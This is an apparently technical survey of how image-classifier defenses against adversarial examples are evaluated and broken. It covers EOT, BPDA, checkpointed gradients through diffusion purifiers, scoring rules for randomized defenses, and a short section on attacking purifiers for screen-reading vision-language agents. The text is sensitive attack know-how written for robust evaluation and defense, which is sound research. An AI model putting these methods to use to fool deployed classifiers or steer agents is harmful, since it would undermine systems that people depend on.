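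### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Against a defense that makes random choices, expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs. With $t$ standing for one random version of the defense, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the attack uses

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x)),y\big).$$

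If four runs of the defense give loss slopes of 0.9, −0.4, 0.6 and −0.5 for one pixel, an attack that uses only one of these runs has an even chance of changing the pixel in the wrong direction. The average slope is 0.15, so a small increase in the pixel's value raises the average loss over the four runs.

Athalye and colleagues used EOT to attack a defense that randomly resizes the image and pads its border. Its designers had tested it with an attack optimized over a small, fixed set of resizings, which left 32.8% accuracy, and they considered an attack over many more computationally impossible. EOT lowered the accuracy to 0%.

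### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A purifier that repeats a step 100 times behaves like a network with 100 extra layers. The chain rule multiplies the effects of all the steps. If each step shrinks the gradient by a factor of 0.8, what remains at the pixels is

$$0.8^{100}\approx 2\times 10^{-10},$$

and if each step enlarges it by a factor of 1.2, the result is about $8\times 10^{7}$. PGD uses only the signs, so a tiny gradient would be good enough in exact arithmetic, but on a computer rounding errors can swamp it. A huge gradient describes the loss only over distances much shorter than a normal attack step.

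When the loop is short, the attacker can unroll it, treating each repetition as a layer and computing the gradient through all of them. For longer loops, BPDA can replace the whole loop with the identity. The attacker can also reparameterize the problem by finding a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the purifier $T$ does not change, so that $T(h(z))=h(z)$ for every $z$. The attack then searches over $z$ instead of pixels. Since $f(T(h(z)))=f(h(z))$, the attack does not have to differentiate through the loop.

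Defense-GAN shows both the appeal and the limits of this trick. Its generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture of a handwritten digit. At test time, the defense searches for the picture $G(z)$ closest to the input and classifies that picture instead. Its designers attacked it by unrolling the search. Even with no limit on the perturbation, they fooled their most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%.

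Athalye and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures by minimizing

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ rewards a wrong label. They always found one, and it needed less than half as much distortion again as an attack on an undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these pictures unchanged and misclassify them. The real version searches imperfectly and shifts them, so they did not work against it. BPDA on the real version succeeded 45% of the time.

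### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the other two were adversarial training and a variant of it. By their own count, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

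PixelDefend is the other purifier that projects images back toward clean data. It uses a network that estimates how probable an image is, and changes the pixels within a set limit to make the image more probable. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier, against perturbations of about 8/255. They dismissed an attack on the full system because unrolling the purification took a lot of computation and made the gradients vanish. BPDA avoided the unrolling and lowered accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not improve its accuracy under attack.

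A poor gradient can also undermine adversarial training. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, an operation with no gradient. Its designers built an attack for such inputs, trained the network against it, and measured 80% accuracy at the same budget. BPDA lowered this to 30%, well below what ordinary adversarial training achieves, because the network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in training.

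### Nine test-time defenses in 2022

Four years later these techniques were well known, but the nine test-time defenses that Croce and colleagues examined still had inflated results. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control).

| Defense | Reported | Re-evaluated | Base model alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF (neural differential equation layer) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
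| Closed-loop control | 50% (34.5% when reproduced) | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purifier (SOAP) | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Discriminator-guided purifier (ATLD+) | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive reversal | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
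| Score-based purifier | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Five of the defenses started from an adversarially trained base model. None improved its robustness, and four reduced it: SODEF by 1.7 points, Hedge Defense by 2.0, AID-Purifier by 5.5 and contrastive reversal by 1.0. Contrastive reversal also made each prediction take about 400 times as long.

The evidence for the smaller drops in robustness is weaker than the evidence that no defense improved it. On 1,000 test images, one percentage point is ten images, and the contrastive defense may have done worse because Croce and colleagues used smaller batches to fit it on one processor. All these figures are upper bounds. But a defense has to show an improvement to justify its extra computation, and none of the five did in these tests.

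The other four defenses did improve the robustness of base models that had little or none. The score-based purifier produced the largest gain, 33.7 points, but was still far less robust than the best adversarially trained networks.

Attacking ATLD+ required no gradient approximation because the defense corrects the image in a single differentiable step. It was originally tested only on adversarial images made against other models. Croce and colleagues backpropagated through the correction step and ran a standard attack with many restarts, which lowered accuracy from 65.07% to 12.6%.

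### SOAP: averaging along the purifier's path

SOAP had the highest cost in the table and lost almost all of its reported robustness. Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, reasoned that a perturbation that disturbs classification should also disturb a second task that needs no labels. Their most successful CIFAR-10 version is the purifier described earlier that brings the classifier's outputs on two altered copies of an image, $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$, into agreement. It runs PGD in reverse, taking five steps that lower

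$$L_{\text{aux}}(x)=\|f(a_1(x))-f(a_2(x))\|_2^2.$$

Repeating this for all eleven correction sizes takes 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification.

Shi and colleagues made adversarial examples against the classifier alone and then purified them. Accuracy was 51.02% under the one-step FGSM and 51.42% under 20 steps of PGD. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 42.11% under PGD. They also tried an attack that took the defense into account, by maximizing

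$$L_{\text{cls}}(x)-\beta L_{\text{aux}}(x),$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. This was meant to produce images that fool the classifier and already look clean to the purifier. As $\beta$ grew, accuracy went up, and they concluded that knowing the defense gave an attacker no advantage.

An attacker who knows the defense can always set $\beta$ to zero, so knowing the defense can't weaken the best available attack. The rise in accuracy therefore meant that the attack's objective was bad. Shi and colleagues themselves observed that the second term obscured the gradient of the first. Both terms were also computed on the image before purification, so their gradients didn't reflect how the five correction steps would change it.

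Croce and colleagues ran the real purifier and recorded the images $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(K)}$ that it produced along the way. BPDA with the identity would use only the gradient at the last of these. They used the average over all of them:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=x^{(k)}}.$$

The attack pushes every image on the purifier's path, not only the last one, toward a wrong label. After 1,000 attack steps, accuracy was 3.7%, compared with 83.7% on clean images.

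### Hedge Defense and AID-Purifier

Hedge Defense starts from a real observation about adversarial examples. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, added small random noise to images that had fooled adversarially trained networks and found that some of them went back to the correct label. They then replaced the noise with a perturbation designed for the purpose, which maximizes the loss for all $C$ classes at once:

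$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_d}\;\sum_{c=1}^{C} L\big(f(x+\delta),c\big).$$

This sum is lowest when the classifier assigns every class the same probability, so maximizing it pushes the image toward a confident prediction. Wu and colleagues argue that this prediction will tend to be correct. Adversarial training flattens the loss for the true class, so the same steps raise the loss more for a false class, where it is steeper.

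Wu and colleagues' defense raised their strongest network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%. The gain was 11.5 points against Square, which doesn't use gradients, but only 2.3 points against PGD. Wu and colleagues explain that Square stops as soon as it finds an error, which leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes, where a small push from the defense can reverse the result. An attacker who expects the push can move the image further past the boundary.

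Hedge Defense starts each search at a random point, which the designers' own adaptive attack did not account for. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradient over four random starts and used BPDA. To save time, they built the attack against a version of the defense with 5 steps instead of 20, then tested the finished images on the full version. Taking the better of this attack and one made on the base model, they measured accuracies of 61.0%, 59.2% and 45.2% for three defended networks, compared with 63.0%, 59.2% and 45.0% for the same networks without the defense. They used a reimplementation because the designers had not released their code, but it roughly matched the published accuracy under the original kind of test.

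AID-Purifier trains a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish attacked images from clean ones using the classifier's internal activations. At test time it takes ten gradient steps that make the image look cleaner to the discriminator. The designers' adaptive attack combined the classification loss with the discriminator's output and did no better than an attack that ignored the defense. When Croce and colleagues transferred images made on the base model, the defense seemed to raise CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 49.3% to 56.0%. Using BPDA to attack through the purifier lowered it to 43.8%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 23.3% without the defense, 32.3% with it against transferred images, and 18.2% with it against BPDA.

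The one exception was SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. At a budget of 12/255, the base model scored only 10.5% and the purified system scored 29.1%, or 25.0% after a longer attack. The gain is real, but the base model was unusually weak. Ordinary adversarial training can reach more than 40% on the same test without a purifier.

### Networks that iterate by design

In some networks the loop is part of the classifier itself. A deep equilibrium model applies one layer over and over until the output stops changing, so that it satisfies

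$$z^*=f_\theta(z^*;x).$$

Researchers expected small disturbances to die out here too, as in a stable neural differential equation. The equation also seems to solve the gradient problem, because it gives an exact gradient that bypasses the iterations:

$$\nabla_x L = J_x^{\top}\,(I-J_z^{\top})^{-1}\,\nabla_{z^*}L.$$

Here $J_x$ and $J_z$ describe how the layer's output changes with the image and with its own previous output. The formula is exact only if the iteration has converged.

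In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) found an adversarially trained model whose output was still far from stable after eight iterations. Ten steps of PGD, using a gradient that is exact only if the model has converged, left accuracy at 79.97%, higher than its 78.24% on clean images. Attacking with a gradient from unrolling the last part of the computation reduced accuracy to 37.07%, and the Square attack, which uses no gradient, reduced it to 5.95%.

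An attack can fail even on a model whose iteration converges. If the defender stops the iteration early and classifies from an intermediate state, an attack on the final state targets the wrong computation. In one model with 50 iterations, such an attack left accuracy at 75.25%. Yang and colleagues reduced it to 12.44% by estimating gradients at the intermediate states. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their two best equilibrium models kept 47.12% and 51.70% accuracy, which they call on par with the 48.51% and 52.19% for ordinary adversarially trained networks of similar size. Their gradients for the equilibrium models were approximate, so those two figures may overstate robustness by more than the figures for the ordinary networks do.

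Neural ordinary differential equations gave a similar result. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) proved that their design is stable, meaning that a small enough change to a layer's input changes its output only slightly. The theorem does not establish that 8/255 is small enough. A network with one such layer and no adversarial training scored 62.35% under 20 steps of PGD, but 0% under an attack that uses a different loss. The researchers traced the apparent robustness to the equation solver, which chooses its step sizes according to the input and so perturbs the gradient. Networks they trained with fixed step sizes scored 0% even under PGD.

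Feedback networks borrow from predictive coding, a theory in which the brain compares its sensory input with its own predictions of that input. *Predify* (2021) introduced a software package of the same name that adds such feedback to existing networks and is meant to move disturbed activations back toward clean ones. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that makes a first guess, uses it to predict its own internal features, blends the predicted features with the actual ones and classifies again.

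With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the version that averages its outputs over all passes kept 48.72% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 42.31% for an ordinary network. The 48.72% comes from a PGD attack on the first pass only. PGD on the whole system was weaker, leaving 55.02%. Huang and colleagues attribute this weakness to approximated gradients and the depth of the unrolled network. They also ran an attack that estimates gradients from random trial changes instead of computing them through the network. It was stronger on the whole system than on the first pass, leaving 58.83% instead of 71.56%. This suggests that the whole system is the better target and that PGD lacked a good gradient for it, so the six-point improvement may not hold under a better attack.

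### How to recognize a failed gradient

Readers can often spot the problem in a paper's own results. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps, as FGSM did against SOAP.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. Images made on another network left thermometer encoding with 67% accuracy, when the designers' white-box attack had left 80%.
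- An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails, as it did against Defense-GAN.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack much more successful.

Croce and colleagues add that an adaptive attack should be stronger than one that ignores the defense. In the published tests of AID-Purifier, the adaptive attack was not stronger. The equilibrium model's accuracy rose under attack, which was an even clearer sign that the attack was not working.

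None of these signs has to appear, because a gradient can be poor without being useless. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and calls the existing checks crude. Attacking the equilibrium model with the unrolled gradient left 37.07% accuracy after ten steps and 36.39% after a thousand, which looks like ordinary convergence. The extent of the gradient's weakness became clear only when Square reduced accuracy to 5.95%.

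## Attacking diffusion purification through its whole denoising chain

Diffusion purification is a random process of about a hundred steps, so an attacker has to deal with both noisy gradients and a long loop. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove random noise from pictures a little at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used such a model as a purifier and called the method DiffPure.

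DiffPure first mixes the image with noise:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\eta.$$

Here $x$ is the image, which an attacker may have altered, and $\eta$ is random noise. The setting $t^*$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise), and $\alpha(t^*)$ falls from 1 toward 0 as $t^*$ grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in about 100 small steps, adding a little fresh noise as it goes, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

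For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, DiffPure uses $t^*=0.1$, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.9. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise added to mask the perturbation has a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly five times the maximum of 0.063 by which the attacker can change each value.

Nie and colleagues gave two theorems in support. The first compares the distribution of clean images with the distribution of attacked images and shows that they become more alike as noise is added to both. The second bounds the distance between the purified image $\hat{x}$ and the clean image $x_0$:

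$$\|\hat{x}-x_0\|\;\le\;\|\delta\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_1+\gamma(t^*)\,C_2,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content of the picture, so the best $t^*$ lies in between.

Neither theorem proves that the classifier will be right. The first is about whole distributions, not the label of any particular image. The bound in the second is smallest at $t^*=0$, when the purifier does nothing, so it can't show that purification brings an image closer to the original. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean ones, from an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 to 3.64. The classifier may still label such an image correctly, because most of the purifier's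 changes are not aimed at fooling it.

### Four ways to get the gradient

Sending a gradient back through the purifier normally requires keeping the internal values of every denoising step in memory. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that this takes up to 25 gigabytes for five steps on a 256-by-256-pixel image. At that rate, 100 steps would take several hundred gigabytes. Attackers have tried four ways to get around this memory requirement.

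The attack that needs the least compute is BPDA with the identity function approximating the purifier, which skips the denoising chain in the backward pass. This works for purifiers that barely change a clean image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression meet this condition, but that diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) measured 81.45% accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA, far higher than under attacks with better gradients.

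Nie and colleagues treated denoising as the solution of a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous change with a random component, and computed the gradient with the adjoint method. This method solves a second equation in the opposite direction, reconstructing the intermediate images and computing the gradient as it goes. Memory use stays constant regardless of the number of steps. The gradient would be correct if the solver were exact, but a numerical solver takes steps of finite size, so the reconstructed images can drift from the original intermediate images.

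Lee and Kim computed the attack's gradients through a shorter denoising chain, then tested the attack on the full purifier. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and a short chain fits in memory. The shorter chain's gradient is only approximate, but it reflects what denoising does to the image.

The fourth method, checkpointing, gives the exact gradient. The program runs the purifier once and stores only the image after each step, together with the random noise used. For 100 steps on CIFAR-10, that is about 307,000 numbers for the images, little more than a megabyte. It then works backward. For each step it recomputes the internal values from the stored image, applies the chain rule

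$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=\Big(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}},$$

and discards those values before moving to the next step. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, brought this technique to attacks on diffusion purifiers and ran it on chains of 1,000 steps, where ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory before 30.

The recomputed steps have to match the original ones exactly. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in the earlier checkpointing code they examined. In some of it, rounding could make the recomputation use slightly different time points from the forward run. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, checked their own version against ordinary backpropagation, and the gradients agreed to within about one part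 in a million.

Checkpointing solves the memory problem but roughly doubles the running time, which was already long. An attack with 200 steps, 20 noise draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw runs the denoising network

$$200\times 20\times 100 = 400{,}000$$

times for a single image, before counting the recomputation and the backward passes. For 512 images the total is about 205 million. Du and colleagues used 100 attack steps instead of 200, and one experiment on 510 small CIFAR-10 images still took nine days. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, needed about a week on eight graphics processors for 1,024 larger photographs from ImageNet, another standard test set.

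### How much the gradient and the attack each contributed

DiffPure's claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 70.64%, measured with AutoAttack and the adjoint method. Lee and Kim lowered it to 46.84% by changing both the gradient and the attack. Their other results make it possible to separate the effects of the two changes.

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD averaged over noise |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
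| Shorter surrogate chain | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Switching only the attack, from AutoAttack to PGD with EOT, did not help, and improving only the gradient lowered accuracy by seven points. Making both changes lowered it by 24 points. PGD with EOT averages gradients, so it needs them to be reasonably accurate. AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim consider a poor fit for randomized defenses, could not make full use of the better gradient.

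Attacks that used the adjoint method also overstated robustness outside diffusion models. When Lee and Kim backpropagated directly through the solver in SODEF, the neural differential equation defense described earlier, its accuracy was 49.28%, compared with 57.76% with adjoint gradients.

DiffAttack reached almost the same figure for DiffPure, 46.88%, by another route. Kang and colleagues worried that the gradient would vanish or explode over such a long chain. They therefore added a second loss that acts partway along it:

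$$L = L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{dev}}.$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss. $L_{\text{dev}}$ is the distance between the image at a given noise level while noise is being added and the image at the same level while it is being removed, averaged over several levels. Raising $L_{\text{dev}}$ makes the purifier reconstruct the image badly.

The second loss was probably unnecessary. Kassis and colleagues compared DiffAttack with an ordinary attack, using their corrected gradients for both. Against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, both attacks left 39.45% accuracy when the defense took a majority vote over ten runs. On ImageNet, DiffAttack was the weaker attack by more than nine points. They think an accurate gradient already steers the denoising network toward images that the classifier gets wrong, and that extra losses only interfere with this.

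### Counting successes against a random defense

DiffPure produces a different purified image each time it runs, so the system mislabels an attacked image with some probability $p$ on each run. The reported accuracy depends heavily on how the tester decides from $p$ whether the attack succeeded.

Suppose $p$ is 5%. If the tester runs the defense once, the attack fails 95% of the time. If the tester runs it 50 times and takes a majority vote, the attack practically never succeeds. But if the tester counts the attack as successful when any of the 50 runs goes wrong, it succeeds with probability

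$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92.$$

The same image counts as almost perfectly safe or almost certainly broken, depending on the rule.

A tester can make this mistake by using an attack program that checks the label after every step and stops at the first error. The program has tried many random draws by then and may have stopped at a lucky one. To examine this, Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack's pipeline on their own images, purified each finished adversarial example 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs. DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%, above the 46.88% that Kang and colleagues had reported. For a purifier based on a discrete diffusion model, the figure rose from 54.69% to 67.65%.

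An evaluation can just as easily make the defense look stronger than it is. If the attack averages over too few draws, its gradient is mostly noise. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) also argue in *DiffHammer* that testing each image only once understates the risk from resubmission, since an attacker who can send the same image ten times needs the defense to fail only once.

The right rule depends on how people use the system. Counting any failure in ten runs makes sense for a login system that locks the account after ten attempts. For a system that classifies each image once, the average over single runs is the relevant number. That average is unbiased but noisy on small samples. Du and colleagues repeated one attack three times on the same 60 images and got 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with a single run per image. With 50 runs per image, the results ranged only from 55.00% to 58.33%.

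### What remains of DiffPure's robustness

The following results are all for DiffPure with a continuous diffusion model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Test | Gradient | Images | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | 512 | One run | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate chain | 512 | One run, mean of five repeats | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 256 | One run | 48.05% |
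| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 256 | Majority of 10 runs | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 256 | Any error in 10 runs | 17.19% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 510 | One run | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 510 | Average of 50 runs | 42.75% |

With one run per image, the three later groups report similar robust accuracy, from 46% to 48%. Most of the drop from Lee and Kim's 46.84% to Du and colleagues' 42.75% comes from the scoring rather than a stronger attack, and samples of about 500 images can differ by a few points by chance. A better test of the exact gradient is Du and colleagues' rerun of the surrogate attack on their 510 images, where robust accuracy was 50.59% with the surrogate and 42.75% with the exact gradient.

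Kassis and colleagues also used a larger classifier for their ten-run results, though Kang and colleagues had found a difference of less than two points between the two sizes. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues wrongly compare their 48.05% with 62.11% from Liu and colleagues, which is the result for a version of DiffPure with a specially retrained diffusion model. For ordinary DiffPure, Liu and colleagues measured 55.96% under a short attack and 48.93% under one with 200 steps and 20 draws.

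Better attacks lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy, but not to zero at this budget. The classifier alone has 0% robust accuracy, so the purifier still adds at least 40 points without retraining the classifier. At the tighter ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Du and colleagues measured 77.65% robust accuracy.

However, DiffPure is no longer competitive with adversarial training. Nie and colleagues had reported an advantage of up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10, but DiffPure's accuracy under attack is less than 50%, compared with about 74 or 75% for the best adversarially trained networks. It also needs about 100 passes through a denoiser before the classifier runs. Liu and colleagues narrowed the accuracy gap a little by training the diffusion model itself on adversarial perturbations, which raised accuracy under their longer attack from 48.93% to 55.76%.

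Nie and colleagues also claimed that a purifier should cope better with unfamiliar attacks, because it assumes nothing about the attack, while adversarial training prepares a network for one kind. Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure with an attack that doesn't limit the change to each pixel. Instead, it limits how different the image looks according to a neural network trained to judge visual similarity. Its changes are smooth and extend over neighboring pixels, so random noise hides them less well. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 runs. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a purifier that withstands this attack better, reports 0.0% accuracy for a related version of DiffPure.

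These near-zero figures are for a different threat model, so they do not continue the series from 70.64% to 42.75%. Adversarial training did no better against the same attack, which left an adversarially trained network with 0.78% accuracy.

### Other purifiers built on generative models

In 2021, Yoon, Hwang and Lee proposed a score-based purifier that was a forerunner of DiffPure. Croce and colleagues lowered its robust accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7%. Lee and Kim measured 33.48% using direct gradients, compared with 66.91% under BPDA. The two groups worked separately and got nearly the same number, so neither result was probably due to a quirk in one attack.

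Du and colleagues measured 35.29% accuracy for a discrete diffusion purifier, so this figure is not a further drop from DiffPure's 42.75%. Both results come from the same attack on the same 510 images, but the discrete purifier uses a different diffusion model with a fixed sequence of noise levels. Earlier testers had mostly attacked such purifiers with BPDA, which left 76.47% accuracy in Du and colleagues' tests.

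Some designs give the attacker's gradient fewer paths back to the input image. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide each denoising step toward a similar image. This guidance is itself a gradient, so an attack has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software does not do by default. Kassis and colleagues say the original evaluation, which reported 92.67% robust accuracy, therefore had no meaningful gradient. With the missing derivatives restored, accuracy was 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 runs.

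Energy-based purifiers have the same difficulty in a longer form. An energy-based model assigns every image a number $U(x)$, which is low for realistic images, and the purifier repeatedly moves the image downhill with some added noise:

$$x^{(k+1)}=x^{(k)}-\frac{s^2}{2}\,\nabla U\big(x^{(k)}\big)+s\,z_k.$$

Here $s$ is the step size and $z_k$ is fresh noise. The defense that Du and colleagues tested takes 1,500 such steps. Its designers had reported 54.90% accuracy under BPDA.

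The exact gradient through this loop depends on the second derivative of $U$. In the original model, the network that computes $U$ is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero and the exact gradient would give the attacker no advantage over BPDA. Du and colleagues therefore trained a smooth version of the model. Its accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under the exact-gradient attack. This is strong evidence that most of the original model's apparent robustness wasn't real either, although the 6.08% was measured on the smooth version.

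### When the attacker knows the noise

To measure how much the secrecy of DiffPure's random draws matters, Liu and colleagues revealed the draws to a white-box attacker in stages. They used a discrete version of DiffPure, which draws noise once to corrupt the image and again at each denoising step.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No draws | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
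| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Revealing only DiffPure's initial noise to the attacker lowered robustness by less than two points, because the noise drawn during denoising still kept the result unpredictable. In a version that adds no noise during denoising, revealing the initial noise removed almost all of the robustness. The original explanation for DiffPure had emphasized the initial noise, which was supposed to wash out the perturbation.

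Liu and Wei found a similar drop in their own setup. Accuracy was 71.9% under plain PGD, 59.3% when PGD averaged over the noise, and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same fixed noise. The perturbations that the attack produced for two different fixed draws had an average correlation of only 0.08, so the attack direction for one draw is nearly unrelated to the direction for another. Averaging over the noise raised the correlation with the best direction for a given draw to 0.17.

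The robustness that remains with fixed noise has a geometric explanation. Liu and Wei took many slightly altered copies of an image, spread over a ball of radius 1.0, and purified them all with the same noise draw. This shrank the radius to about 0.24, roughly a factor of four, so the classifier behind the purifier faced a much smaller perturbation. Less noise gave less shrinkage and less robustness. With half as many noising steps, the purifier shrank differences by a factor of about three, and accuracy with fixed noise was only 8.6%.

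Liu and Wei count only this shrinkage as genuine robustness and call the rest gradient masking, which goes too far for a system whose random draws are secret. A perturbation that works for one draw and fails for most others is a weak adversarial example against a system that makes new draws each time. Liu and colleagues made this point with an experiment in which the attacker knew 128 possible sets of draws and had to attack them all at once. The loss rose much less than in an attack on a single known set.

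Even so, the figures for unknown noise are upper bounds, and nobody knows how far better attacks could lower them. Wang and colleagues think averaging weakens attacks because gradients from different runs can conflict, so they built DiffHammer to concentrate on the runs that are easiest to fool. With the corrected gradients of Kassis and colleagues, DiffPure's majority vote was correct on only three fewer images out of 256 under DiffHammer than under an ordinary attack. Against another diffusion purifier, DiffHammer did clearly worse than the ordinary attack.

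A predictable random number generator is the practical risk for anyone running such a system. If an attacker can learn or guess the seed, the relevant accuracy in Liu and colleagues' test is 16.80% rather than 47.27%.

### Purifiers for agents that read screens

By late 2026 researchers were applying diffusion purifiers to vision-language agents, which look at images such as web pages and decide what to do next. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests several of these purifiers with an attack that follows most of the practices above. The attacker knows the defense, averages over its noise and pushes the agent toward a chosen decision. The attack uses checkpointing to compute exact gradients through every denoising step, and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression.

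The study also tests whether the attack is strong enough, using shopping pages and two of the purifiers, DC-4 and G@0.2. Rescoring the attacked pages with 32 fresh noise draws changed accuracy by at most 2.6 points, so lucky draws had little effect. Running the attack for longer, up to 180 steps with an additional restart, lowered DC-4's accuracy by 2.5 points on 20 pages and G@0.2's by 15 points, with an uncertainty range of 2.5 to 30 for G@0.2. The standard attack had therefore stopped too early against G@0.2, and the accuracy measured with it is probably too high.

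The last check raised the budget on ten pages from 8/255 to 128/255. At the largest budget, DC-4 still had 30% accuracy and G@0.2 had 35%. An attacker with that budget can turn a whole page a uniform gray, leaving nothing to read, so any correct decisions must come from guessing, from information the agent gets elsewhere, or from the attack failing to find the best perturbation.

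## Checking with transferred and gradient-free attacks

A tester who doubts a defense's gradient can compare the white-box result with attacks that don't use that gradient. A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradient and run a black-box attack instead, so the best white-box attack must be at least as strong as any black-box one. If a white-box attack leaves 70% accuracy and a black-box attack leaves 45%, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples, usually because of gradient masking. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, contrast this with cryptography, where a system that is secure against an attacker with full knowledge is also secure against one with less. A failed white-box attack on a classifier doesn't show that black-box attacks will fail too, because it may have failed only for lack of a good gradient.

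The comparison that takes the least compute is a transfer attack from the base model, whose gradients are usually reliable. It is only as strong as the attack on the base model. When Croce and colleagues examined the ATLD+ purifier, they found that images made on its own base model worked less well than images made on a different adversarially trained network. The base model turned out to mask its gradients too, with an accuracy of 65.40% under one common attack and 7.7% under a stronger one.

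### Random search with class scores

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed a search that needs only the classifier's score for each class. It tries to lower the margin

$$f_y(\hat{x})-\max_{k\neq y} f_k(\hat{x}),$$

which is the correct class's lead over its closest rival and turns negative when the classifier makes a mistake. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving every color value up or down by the full budget. It then picks a square at a random position, moves each color in that square all the way up or all the way down, and queries the classifier. If the margin was 3.1 and is now 2.8, the attack keeps the change. If it is now 3.2, the attack undoes it. The squares become smaller as the search goes on.

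Squares work well because convolutional networks process images through small square filters, and a square patch completely covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. On one ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 339 when it changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square with ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, PGD from a single random start left accuracy at 69.2%. A hundred starts lowered it to 36.0%, and a single run of Square lowered it to 2.4%. The large effect of the extra starts was already a sign that PGD was getting stuck, since more steps and more starts should make little difference to an attack that is working well.

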